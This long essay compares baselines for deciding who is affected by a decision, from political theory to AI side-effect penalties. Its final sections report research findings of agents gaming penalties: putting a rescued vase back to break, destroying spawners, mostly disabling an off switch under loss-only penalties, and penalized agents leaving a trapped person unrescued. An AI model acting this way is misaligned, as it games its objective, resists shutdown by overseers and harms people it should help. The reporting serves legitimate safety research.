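Owen then draws a more modest conclusion than Goodin about what being affected entitles people to. He considers two arguments for treating the all-affected principle as a criterion of inclusion, one based on people's interlinked interests and the other on tracking power. He finds that neither supports this use of the principle, but that both support a duty of justification, under which decision-makers owe reasons to the people whose interests they affect. For votes within an established state, he turns to a version of the all-subjected principle. He keeps the all-affected principle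 for an earlier stage, to identify the "pre-political" group that decides whether to form a state.

This makes the wide option set less of a problem. A council cannot hold a vote of everyone its budget might have helped, but it can publish its reasons for choosing flood defences over a clinic. The view also fits the rejected job applicants well, since they can reasonably expect a fair hearing and an explanation but not a seat on the committee. The drawback is that an explanation gives people no power over the result. Ana would probably not accept a well-argued explanation in place of a vote on whether to flood her farm.

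### Gains and losses

The stake test measures how much a person's position varies between options, but not whether she stands to gain or lose. Ana's stake of 8 depends only on how she fares under the two options, so it would be the same if her farm were already under water and the town were considering draining it.

Suppose another town upstream built its own dam fifty years ago and is now deciding whether to remove it. With the dam, a farming family is at 2 because its land lies under the reservoir, and a man with a house on the low bank is at 10. Without the dam, the family would be at 10 and the man at 4. These are the same numbers as Ana's and Ben's, so the stake test gives 8 and 6 in both towns. Compared with what would happen if neither council made a decision, building the dam in the river town makes Ana lose and Ben gain, while removing the dam upstream makes the family gain and the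 man lose. If only people who stand to lose get a vote, Ana gets one and the family does not, although the two pairs of options are identical.

Lagerspetz thinks only harms can create a right to participate, and that this is so clear that people usually leave it unsaid. He compares the principle with John Stuart Mill's rule that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. He does not say which baseline would identify the harms, and his other commitments make it hard to supply one. He also counts people for whom only the losing option would have changed anything, which fits the stake test. But the restriction to losses excludes nobody from that test's list. To exclude anyone, Lagerspetz needs a baseline such as the status quo, which he then has to defend against objections.

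A theorist could take a middle position on which gains count, but for less than losses. Let b be a person's baseline level, L the distance by which her worst option falls below b, and G the distance by which her best option rises above it. Her claim is then

L + λG

where λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight given to gains. Measured from what would happen without a decision, Ana has L = 8 and G = 0, while the upstream family has L = 0 and G = 8. With λ at 0, which is the losses-only view, their claims are 8 and 0. With λ at one half, they are 8 and 4. With λ at 1, both are 8. In that case, L and G add up to the whole distance between a person's worst and best options, and b no longer matters, as long as it lies somewhere between them. So the stake test can do without a baseline only if gains count for as much as losses.

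Andreas Bengtson, a political theorist, argues in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* that gains and losses should both count as ways of being affected. He quotes several theorists who suggest otherwise. Whelan read the all-affected principle as a way to protect the passive many from costs that others impose on them, and Ben Saunders doubted that anyone needs to enfranchise people before doing them good. The two main reasons Bengtson finds for the principle in the literature are self-government and the opportunity a say gives people to protect their interests. He argues that neither justifies counting only losses.

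Dov's case shows why this is plausible. He has an interest in getting the clinic, and other people's votes can defeat that interest just as they can defeat Ana's interest in keeping her farm. His self-government is also at stake, because if other people decide whether his life will improve, they are running part of it, however kindly they do it. Bengtson thinks the question matters for immigration policy, among other things. Someone hoping to enter a richer country mostly stands to gain from being let in, so if only losses relative to her present situation count, the vote on admissions need not include her.

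Saunders's doubt is still somewhat persuasive when a benefit burdens nobody and all its recipients would welcome it. A donor who offers a village a free well should not need the villagers' votes before making the offer. But the villagers have a stake in where the well goes, and any who would rather have a school have a stake in that choice too, if a school is a real option. Their claim concerns the choice among benefits, which the losses-only view leaves out because every option makes them better off than before.

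There may still be a reason to treat losses differently after the vote. Once the river town builds the dam, Cleo still counts as affected under the stake test, as Ana does, because she would have lost 4 points if the town had built the barrier. But Cleo's café is open and her view is intact, while Ana has lost her farm. If the town has money to compensate people, Ana should get it. This is a reason to use a baseline for compensation, but it does not show that Cleo should have had no vote while the barrier was still possible.

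### Has the baseline question gone away?

When the stake test is used to decide who votes, most of the baseline question becomes a question about which options to include. People can argue about that before the result is known, and much of the evidence they need is on record, such as the terms of the grant and the limits of the council's powers. They don't have to agree on how things would have gone without the town, or on whether the present is a fair starting point. The same options also apply to every resident, so Ana and Dov cannot each pick the comparison that suits them.

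But the option set determines who counts, just as the baseline did. A narrow set lets the person who writes the ballot exclude people, and a very wide set includes everyone in the world. Legal authority and capacity are a sensible limit, and they would settle Dov's case if the grant allowed the clinic. If it did not, he would remain at 3 whichever project the town built, so his stake in the vote would be zero. He could still complain that a grant for the town ought to have covered people like him. That complaint is about what he is owed, and we cannot judge it by comparing the options the grant does allow.

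## Can a fair or neutral benchmark replace these comparisons?

Dov's complaint that the grant should have covered people like him relies on a neutral benchmark, such as a decent minimum, a fair share, or whatever a person is entitled to. By that benchmark, a decision affects Dov if it leaves him below it, even if he has always been there.

A benchmark doesn't require a forecast of what would happen without the decision. It also avoids Sunstein's objection to using the status quo as the baseline, because it does not treat the existing distribution as natural. But different benchmarks would count very different people as affected if, for example, the town spent the grant on the dam.

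| Benchmark | Who falls short of it |
|---|---|
| A decent minimum of 8 | Ana, Dov, Fay |
| An equal share of the grant | everyone except Ben |
| Keeping the property one owns | Ana |

The whole grant goes to protecting Ben's house, so the other five get none of it, including Eve, who needs nothing. Ana is the only person who loses something she owned. If the town builds the barrier instead, Cleo's café loses its view of the river, but the law often gives owners no right to a view. Where Cleo has no such right, she loses nothing she owned, so the barrier affects nobody on the property benchmark.

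### The slave owner's proposal

Philosophers developed much of the theory of such benchmarks while writing about coercion. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he agrees, so telling them apart requires a comparison. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, Robert Nozick's 1969 article of the same name distinguished a statistical baseline (the normally expected course of events) from a moral one (the morally required course).

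The normal and moral baselines usually give the same result. A robber who says "your money or your life" makes a threat on either baseline, since people normally don't shoot strangers and morally mustn't. The baselines give different results in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, regardless of how the slave behaves. One day the owner says that he will skip the next beating if, and only if, the slave performs a certain task.

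Suppose the slave's day is worth 2 with a beating, 5 with the task and 8 with neither. The proposal is an offer compared with his normal day, because it lets him rise from 2 to 5, but a threat compared with the day that morality requires, because he ends up below 8 whichever he chooses.

Nozick concludes that the owner is threatening the slave, because the slave prefers the morally required course of events. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) compares this with another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands a disagreeable task as well. We can suppose that morality requires the supplier to sell no drugs. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick uses that as the baseline and again finds a threat.

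The tax that would pay for Dov's clinic would lower Eve from 9 to 8 and raise Dov from 3 to 4. If the town owes everyone at least 8, the tax affects both of them under Nozick's rule. Eve prefers the normal course of events, which leaves her at 9, and Dov prefers the required one, which would put him at 8, so the tax leaves each below their preferred baseline. The minimum of 8 on its own counts only Dov as affected, because Eve never falls below it. The status quo baseline counts only Eve if only losses matter.

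Including both seems right. But the rule lets each person choose the more favourable comparison. Eve's and Dov's choices add up to 17, and they have only 12 between them under either option, so no decision the council could take would leave both of them unaffected.

Alan Wertheimer developed the moral baseline further in his book *Coercion* (1987). On his "two-pronged" theory, as Kiener describes it, a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful and the victim is morally entitled to give in. For example, a person may damage a car to save his arm, but may not kill someone to save his flowers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted several baselines and thought the choice among them depends on what is at issue. Deciding when coercion is wrong, or when it reduces the victim's responsibility, still seems to need a moral baseline.

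The same notes point out that it can be hard to say what one person owes another. Throwing someone overboard violates her rights, but it is less clear that refusing an easy rescue does. If it doesn't, a passing sailor could demand a fortune to rescue a drowning swimmer without threatening her. Similarly, if the town owes Ben no protection from floods, it could demand most of the value of his house in return for a barrier, and on a moral baseline this would be an offer rather than a threat.

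### The rejected suitors

Nozick returned to the question of what people are entitled to in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). For him, moral rights exist before political institutions and limit what those institutions may do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains. The example of the four suitors comes from this book. On an entitlement benchmark, the three whom the woman rejects may be heartbroken, but they lose nothing that was theirs. She would lose something if all five voted on whom she should marry, because that decision is hers.

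Arrhenius reaches the same result by giving her a veto, without denying that her choice affects the suitors. The two approaches give different answers in another of Nozick's examples. Thidwick is a moose in a children's story who has other animals living in his antlers. Nozick asks whether Thidwick must obey if the animals vote against his crossing the lake to where food is more plentiful. They have no right to his antlers, so on an entitlement benchmark they have no claim. Arrhenius replies that if they were competent beings who would die from the crossing, while Thidwick would only miss some greener grass by staying, they should have a vote and perhaps a veto.

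Arrhenius's answer is the more plausible one if the animals' lives depend on it. It suggests that a person can have a claim to a say in what happens to something that belongs to someone else.

Nozick did not intend his benchmark to rescue the all-affected principle. He argued that once we set aside decisions other people have a right to make and acts that would violate our rights, it is unclear whether any decisions remain in which being affected could entitle us to a say. If flooding Ana's farm violates her rights, the town may not do it, whatever the vote, and if it does not, the town had no duty to leave her what she lost.

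A defender of democracy can reply that votes help to create entitlements in the first place. The political theorist Joseph Carens makes a related point in a chapter of *Membership within and beyond Borders*, a part of the volume that Fung and Gray (2024) edited. When Nozick wrote, American law did not allow same-sex marriage. If two of the woman's four suitors in Nozick's example had been women, she could not have chosen freely among the four, because the democratic process had already ruled out those two.

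If people are entitled only to what the law gives them, the two women lost nothing they were entitled to when the marriage law excluded them. A moral benchmark could count them as affected, but then we need to know what morality entitles people to.

Legal entitlements also have an awkward history as a basis for voting. Lagerspetz writes that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on the tax they paid. Prussia divided its voters into three classes by tax, and each class chose a third of the electors, so the richest 13 to 20 per cent of adult men could dominate its politics. Defenders of such systems partly justified them by claiming that public decisions had a greater effect on people with more property. Lagerspetz calls these systems instruments of class domination, but finds the ideologies behind them internally consistent.

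### What is wrong with being affected?

An entitlement benchmark might still help with a problem that Miklósi (2012) raises in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*. Defenders of global democracy often argue that everyone affected by a decision should be able to take part in it, and that because of economic interdependence, decisions now affect people across the world. Miklósi objects that they don't adequately specify what is supposed to be wrong with being affected. Excluding people does seem wrong in some cases, but he argues that inequality alone explains why.

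Two rich countries might each have taxes that cost some workers in the other their jobs. A rich country might also subsidise its cotton growers and ruin farmers in a poor country that has no comparable means of hurting it. Individual workers and farmers may lose equally large amounts. If only the second case seems wrong, the size of the effect cannot explain why, but the inequality between the countries might.

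Under an entitlement benchmark, the subsidy wrongs the farmers by leaving them with less than they are entitled to. The obvious remedy is then to give them what they lack, which a treaty or a court could do without giving them a vote. Likewise, if Ana is entitled only to the value of her farm and the town pays her that in full, she has no further complaint under the benchmark, though she might reasonably still want to have voted on whether to flood it.

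If the entitlement includes a say in the decision, the all-affected principle implies that people who are entitled to a say should have one. This is true, but it doesn't help us decide who should be on the electoral roll.

This leaves the principle without an obvious foundation. In *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021), Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen ask why being affected should give anyone a right to inclusion. They reject the three reasons they find in the literature (interest protection, self-government and welfare) and two of their own (equal relations and fairness). A defender who bases the principle on a decent minimum or a fair share would therefore have to show how that differs from an appeal to welfare or fairness. This is less of a problem for Miklósi, who uses inequality to replace the principle rather than support it.

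### Harm without a comparison

Some philosophers have tried to define harm without asking how the person would otherwise have fared. In 1999, Seana Shiffrin proposed that harms are conditions, such as pain or injury, that cut people off from the lives they would choose. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2004 and 2009 that an act harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or early death, even if she is no worse off than she would otherwise have been. Harman offered this as a sufficient condition, so there could be other ways to harm someone.

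One motive for these accounts is that some people would not exist in the baseline. Suppose a policy of carelessly burying toxic waste injures people two centuries later, but also changes so many lives that none of those people would have existed without it. Their baseline level v(i, b) is then undefined, yet it seems natural to say that the waste harms them.

Shiffrin also describes a rich man who drops gold bars from an aeroplane onto people he cannot otherwise reach. One bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man is better off overall, and may even be glad about it, but Shiffrin thinks the donor harmed him. If only overall losses count, he had no claim to a say, but on Shiffrin's account it makes sense that someone should have asked him first.

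This kind of benchmark handles preemption well in the river town. Our town puts Ana in a bad state if it floods her farm, even if the neighbouring town would have flooded it anyway. Dov is in a bad state too, but neither the dam nor the barrier causes it, so he does not count as affected. Under the decent minimum of 8, by contrast, only how people end up matters, not what caused it.

This account then depends on what caused the bad state, though. When the town builds nothing and the river floods Ben's house, he is in a bad state, and we again have to ask whether failing to act can cause harm. The account also has trouble with partial improvements. The clinic raises Dov only to 4, which is still a bad state. It would be strange to say that the clinic harms him, but the most natural reason to deny it is that he would otherwise have been at 3, which brings back the comparison.

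### Should Dov vote on the dam?

The decent minimum gives Dov a say in the choice between the dam and the barrier, though neither would change his life. He could still use that say, for example by supporting the dam in return for a promise that next year's grant will pay for the clinic. But a vote is worth trading whatever the town is deciding, so this supports giving Dov a permanent vote as a member of the town and does not show that the dam affects him.

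A compromise is to apply the benchmark to people's stakes instead of to their final positions. Let m be the minimum, and count only the part of a person's stake that lies below it. If a person's shortfall under option y is

d(i, y) = max(m − v(i, y), 0)

then the stake that counts is max d(i, y) − min d(i, y), taken over all the options. With m at 8 and the clinic among the options, the figures are as follows.

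| | Whole stake | Stake below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 |
| Cleo | 4 | 2 |
| Dov | 1 | 1 |
| Fay | 0 | 0 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 |

Dov's share of the total rises from 1 in 19 to 1 in 13, because his whole stake has to do with a very poor life, while part of everyone else's stake has to do with comfort. If the council drops the clinic, his stake is zero on either measure.

Eve could object that this version gives her no vote on the tax that pays for the clinic. Her stake is 1 on the ordinary measure, but all of it lies above 8, so it counts for nothing, and Dov alone would vote on whether to tax her. It may well be fair for Eve to pay, but it isn't fair to deny her a say because she is comfortable.

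### Who sets the benchmark?

Someone also has to choose the number 8. If the town builds the dam, the people below the minimum vary with its level.

| Minimum | Who falls below it |
|---|---|
| 3 | Ana |
| 5 | Ana, Dov |
| 8 | Ana, Dov, Fay |
| 10 | Ana, Dov, Fay, Eve |

One of the main questions in a town's politics is how well its poorest people should be able to live. A councillor who thinks the town owes nobody more than 3 would leave Dov off the roll, and Dov could not then vote against that view.

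Zimmerman raised this objection against moral baselines for coercion. Socialists and defenders of the market have long argued about whether capitalism coerces workers who must take a poor job or starve. If a proposal is coercive only when it violates someone's rights, the two sides must first settle whether capitalist property is just, and by then "the only real issue would already have been decided."

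Lagerspetz makes a similar point about weighting votes by interests. Such weighting assumes that everyone already agrees on the issues, the interests, the size of the effects and a fair way to balance them, but in ordinary politics people disagree about all four.

Benchmarks can also reverse the order of explanation. Zimmerman quotes the philosopher John Harris on a drunk who falls face down in a puddle while a bystander does nothing. Harris says the bystander has a duty to help because the drunk will die without help, so the duty is not what makes the death a consequence of the bystander's failure. The all-affected principle seems to work in the same order, since a decision's effects on Ana are supposed to explain why she has a claim. If we have to know her claims before we can tell whether the decision affects her, the effects can no longer explain why she has them.

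Arrhenius replies to Whelan that who is affected is a question of truth, not one for a prior vote. He points out that no utilitarian has ever proposed using the principle of utility to decide what well-being is. A defender of benchmarks can argue the same way about justice. If the town really owes Dov a decent minimum, it owes him one however anyone votes, so no earlier vote is needed.

This removes the logical regress but leaves open who may act on the answer while people disagree about it. Arrhenius partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that everyone should ideally take part in a single vote on what counts as being affected, though that is impossible in practice.

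The defence is also less useful for a benchmark than for the stake test. Both need a scale of well-being, and choosing one is already a moral matter because the scale has to leave out nosy preferences. A benchmark also needs a level on that scale. If we knew for certain what level the town owed each resident, we would already know much of what the vote was supposed to decide.

Leaving morality out altogether carries the opposite danger. In *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), Matt Zwolinski discusses Robert Hale, an American legal theorist who argued in 1923 that property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's power to exclude others. Zwolinski objects that, by the same reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it. If the concept of coercion covers everything, it cannot pick out the cases worth criticising. Zwolinski suggests identifying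 coercion without moral judgments, then using them to decide how much each instance matters.

Goodin's nearly universal electorate has a similar problem, and Zwolinski's division of labour could help there too. The stake test can identify whom a decision affects, and judgments about justice can help determine how much say those people get and what kind.

Carens uses justice in another way, to limit which options a democracy may choose. His example is a rich country that would admit more temporary workers if it could give them fewer rights. Someone might argue that would-be migrants should have a say in this trade-off. Carens answers that if morality entitles workers to certain rights, the country may not take those rights away even if the workers agree, because "desperate people will agree to almost anything."

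Used this way, a benchmark changes what people have at stake before anyone works out who is affected. If the law required any town that floods a farm to compensate the farmer until she is back at 8, the dam would leave Ana at 8 instead of 2. Her stake would fall from 8 to 2, which is less than Cleo's 4, so she would have less say over the dam.

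## Which baselines have been tried in AI systems?

Engineers who build AI systems have had to choose among several of the same baselines. Their aim was to build a machine that would finish its task without needless damage, rather than to decide who may vote. Damage means a change for the worse, so it too has to be judged against a baseline.

Most of this work began in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program, called the agent, tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn reward. The designer decides what earns reward and often considers only the task. Suppose a robot earns points for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot loses no points for breaking the vase, so it walks straight through. Researchers call an unintended result like this a side effect. The designer could deduct points for broken vases, but would then have to think of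 everything else in the room that could go wrong.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for one penalty that would cover all of these cases. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also stop a robot cook from making an omelette, because nobody can put an egg back together. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that a large enough reward could outweigh it. At each time step the agent receives

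r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here t counts time steps, s_t is the state of the agent's surroundings at step t, and a_t is the action it takes. The reward for the task is r, d measures how far the actual state is from a baseline state, s′, and β sets the weight of that distance. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for making the omelette.

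### Three baselines

The formula works only once the designer has chosen s′, and there are three standard choices:

- The starting state, s_0, is how things stood when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline, s_t^(0), is how things would stand now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, s_t^(t−1), is how things would stand now if the agent had done everything it did except its last action, and had done nothing instead.

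The number in brackets is the step after which the imagined agent stops acting. The starting-state baseline is the same as the status quo baseline, and inaction since the start is the same as the no-decision baseline. Stepwise inaction is a no-decision baseline that the designer resets before every action.

"Doing nothing" can be defined in more than one way for AI systems too. Krakovna and colleagues use a null action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed comparing the world with one in which nobody ever turned the system on. These baselines can differ, as they did for Norcross's torturer, who could either sit still at the buttons or never have been in the room.

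Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed the stepwise baseline in 2019, and Krakovna and colleagues developed a variant of it in a revision of their own paper.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds, each with one trap. In the first, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt, and a customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can take the dish off the belt on the way or leave it alone, and the trip is equally long either way.

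In the second world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the third, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can still be moved.

They also needed a measure of distance, d. The simplest one, unreachability, asks how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline state. Their own measure, relative reachability, asks how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

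d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum is over every possible state s, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (certainly). In the discounted version, a state that takes longer to reach counts as partly lost. Turner's measure, attainable utility, replaces the states with a set of goals and calculates how much the agent's ability to achieve each goal has changed.

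Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning program for 10,000 episodes on each combination of baseline and measure, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored behaviour from 0, for what they feared, to 1, for what they wanted. They tried each penalty at eight strengths (β) from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever worked best, so a score of 0 means the penalty failed at every strength they tried. The table shows the results for discounted relative reachability.

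| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | takes the customer's dish | leaves it alone | leaves it alone |
| Vase | saves it | saves it, then lets it break | saves it |
| Box | keeps it movable | keeps it movable | keeps it movable |

With no penalty, the agent mostly left the sushi alone and scored 0.8. With a penalty for changes from the starting state, it scored 0. Nobody can restore the dish once the customer has eaten it, so the meal counted as a large change, and the agent prevented it to avoid the penalty. The status quo baseline leads to the same mistake about Fay, whose fish are dying whatever the town builds, and the result there was a pointless vote.

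Inaction since the start avoids this, because the customer eats in the imagined world too. But the vase also breaks in that world, so after saving it, the agent loses points at every later step for the difference. If it loses 1 point for each step the vase is off the belt, keeping the vase safe for 18 steps leaves 32 of the 50 points, while putting it back after 2 steps leaves 48. So the agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. This is like the town saving Ben's house from the river and then knocking it down because the river would have destroyed it anyway. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in this environment, so the penalty made things worse here as well.

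The box test shows a fault in the distance measure, not the baseline. Any push makes it impossible to return to the exact original state, so unreachability gave every push the maximum penalty and scored 0 with all three baselines. For the same reason, it would penalize breaking a hundred vases the same as breaking one.

Stepwise inaction did well in all three worlds when Krakovna and colleagues combined it with relative reachability or attainable utility. The agent is penalized once for each change, at the step when it makes it, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. The method needs to look ahead, though. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the vase is still whole when the states are compared, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The designers therefore simulated what would follow from both states if the agent did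 nothing, and compared the two futures.

These tests gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, which an agent outside a grid world would not have. Doing nothing is also an unsafe baseline in tasks such as driving, where a moment of inaction can cause a crash.

Another test included an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents using versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalized only losses usually disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. This is probably because an agent that stays on can do more than one that has been switched off, so disabling the switch causes no loss to penalize. Lagerspetz's view that only losses give people a claim raises a similar question about which gains matter. Penalizing every difference, however, also discourages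 the agent from improving anything.

None of these formulas has a term for a person. They represent the customer's lost meal only as states that the agent can no longer reach, and they represent a box in a corner the same way. Reachability also depends on what the agent could bring about, not on what the customer could. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight, perhaps by learning from people which ones they value. A meal would then count for more than a box, but the formula would still measure how much the agent had changed the world, rather than whether the customer has a claim to a say.

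### When the world is random

In the sushi restaurant, doing nothing always leads to the same result, but in most places the result depends partly on chance. If the river town did nothing for ten years, the flood might come in the third year or the ninth. If we compared the town with a single imagined future, we would blame the council for a difference caused by chance.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built test worlds with this problem in mind. The worlds run on Conway's Game of Life, in which dots on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Patterns of dots can sit still, blink, or spread across the board. Some boards contain "spawners", which create new dots at random. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns in marked places, and is tested on whether it wrecks other patterns in the process.

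To measure the damage, they run a copy of the board without the agent for as long as the agent played, then record the next 1,000 states. They also record the 1,000 states after the agent's turn. For each kind of dot, they work out how often it occupies each square in each set. The distance between the sets is the least work needed to turn one pattern of frequencies into the other, counting both how much moves and how far. A dot that shifts by one square adds a little, and a dot that appears from nowhere adds as much as one that came from far away.

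The comparison is still noisy, since on the random patterns two sets of 1,000 states differ by about 10% even if the agent touches nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley used the measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it might learn to satisfy the test without becoming safer in general.

Training used a penalty that took less compute and penalized the agent for every square that differed from its starting state. On boards without spawners, a moderate penalty reduced the damage, though the agents remained far from safe, and a heavier one made them do almost nothing. On boards with spawners, the penalty backfired. The agents tended to destroy the spawners so that no new dots would appear, which is the same problem as in the simpler stolen sushi example.

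### Counterfactual harm

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned a philosophical account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account that Klocksiem defends, into a quantity that an algorithm can use.

Richens and colleagues open with the example of a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive with either one, because half of the 40 whom treatment 1 doesn't cure survive anyway. But treatment 2 kills 20 people, 10 of whom would have lived without it. Treatment 1 kills nobody, and Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer it.

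To express the difference, they compare what happened with what a default action would have produced for the same person. If the agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = E[max{0, U(ā, x, Y*) − U(a, x, y)}]

Here ā is the default action, Y* is the outcome it would have led to, and U measures how good a result is for the person. E is the average over what might have happened, given what did happen. The formula uses the default action as the baseline and counts a person as affected by any loss, however small, but not by gains. If surviving counts as 1 and dying as 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

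Benefit has the same formula with the two terms swapped. An action's expected gain over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2, so an algorithm that maximizes survival ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract an extra penalty, α · h, where α sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. Any α above zero favours treatment 1.

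They say explicitly that the default need not be doing nothing. For a medicine it might be a placebo, and in a negligence case it might be what a competent doctor would normally do. The choice of default matters. Suppose treatment 2 is the standard care, and patients whom one treatment fails are as likely as any others to be saved by the other. Of every 100 patients given treatment 1, 16 then die whom treatment 2 would have saved. By that default, treatment 1 harms those 16 patients, even though it never kills anyone.

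Avoiding harm is also different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has $80 in the stock market, and an AI assistant can leave it there, increase or reduce the investment, cash it in, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalizes variation in her returns never makes that trade, and it may cash in her investment, because it counts the market's swings as effects of its own actions. An assistant that avoids harm compares each option with leaving the investment alone. The market would have swung anyway, so the swings cancel out in the comparison, and the assistant never lowers her expected return.

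Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trial data for aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug. They modeled how much each daily dose reduces symptoms, with zero as the default dose. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg. With α at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small gains in effect came with steep increases in harm, so a lower dose could avoid 90% of the harm while losing only 2% of the effect. These are the model's predictions, not results in patients who took the lower dose.

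They also proved a more general result about algorithms whose score depends only on what happened. A designer could make such an algorithm avoid treatment 2 by penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more heavily. But under mild conditions, there is always some change in how the treatments work that would make the algorithm choose an option with more harm than another option and no more expected utility, even after retraining. Their penalty avoids this whatever the change, provided that the algorithm knows how actions cause outcomes.

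### Can anyone measure the harm?

Most of the criticism is about that proviso because, as Sarvet and Stensrud pointed out, a trial never shows both outcomes for the same patient. The two treatments above would produce the same trial results, with 80 in 100 treated patients surviving, compared with 50 in 100 untreated patients. Given those results, either treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100. Richens and colleagues accept that their measure needs a causal model as well as data, and they offer upper limits for cases where nobody has such a model.

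*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) contrasts their definition with an "interventionist" one, which does not depend on how each patient's two possible outcomes are related. The interventionist definition is close to the one based on averages that Sarvet and Stensrud favour.

In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025), Koch and Imai score decisions by a loss, which is higher for worse decisions and can depend on what every option would have done for the person. They assume that, among patients with the same recorded features, which treatment someone gets is unrelated to how they would respond. Under that assumption, data can show which of two ways of deciding has the lower expected loss if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each option, plus a part that does not depend on the decision.

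The reason is that each separate term has an average, which can be measured in a group of patients who took that option. A "do no harm" rule cannot be split into separate terms. It treats killing a patient who would have lived as worse than failing to save one who would have died, so applying it requires knowing how many patients are of each kind. The penalty of Richens and colleagues cannot be split up either when the outcome is survival, since it counts people who die with the treatment and would have lived without it.

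Koch and Imai also found that when there are only two options, an additive loss always gives the same advice as some ordinary loss that ignores what might have been. So when a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient, only a non-additive loss can give advice that no ordinary loss would give, and unlike an additive loss, it needs assumptions that data cannot check.

With three options, a penalty based on what another treatment would have done can change which treatment is preferred. Suppose a standard treatment saves 80% of patients and a more invasive experimental one saves 85%, at the same cost. Minimizing an ordinary loss favors the experimental treatment. If we add a penalty for using it on someone whom the standard treatment would have saved, the standard treatment is preferred when the penalty exceeds 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.06, where failing to save a patient counts as a loss of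 1. The calculation uses only averages that a trial can estimate.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions instead of using a fixed default. A person is harmed if the action that is better on average turns out worse for her than the other would have. If people respond very differently, the share harmed can be large even when the average gain is positive.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still uses a fixed default. It defines a "counterfactual harm gap" between a decision and that default, and shows that an AI's behaviour gives approximate information about how much harm the AI expects its decisions to cause. This information about the AI's beliefs can be useful even if nobody can measure the harm itself.

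### Where the methods stand in 2026

The penalties of 2018 and 2019 did not become standard. Exact relative reachability has to compare every pair of states, which is feasible on a small grid but not in a setting as complex as an office. Researchers still use the baselines, though, and a newer gridworld experiment shows most clearly what stepwise inaction leaves out.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an agent a side-effect penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that step and counts only losses. The agent acts in six worlds based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. It earns reward for reaching a goal quickly and can smash vats, and in four of the worlds a person is trapped in a vat.

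When a vat with a person trapped inside stood on the shortest path, an agent with no penalty freed the person 98.7% of the time, because the vat was in the way. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%, and it was 0.2% or less in the other three worlds with a trapped person. Smashing the vat counts as a loss compared with doing nothing, while leaving the person inside is not penalized. Likewise, on the no-decision baseline, the town's choice to build nothing does not affect Ben.

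Tong and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward based on how an action would change things for someone in the other person's position. The agent estimates this from its own experience, which includes getting stuck in vats. With both terms, the rescue rate was at least 99.5% in all four worlds. The baseline stayed the same, and the agent began to rescue people only when its reward also included their situation. The designers had still decided whose situation counted.

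Penalties measured from a null action have also been used for agents built on language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace Turner's goals with scores from several overseers, and penalize an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default, such as deferring or doing nothing.

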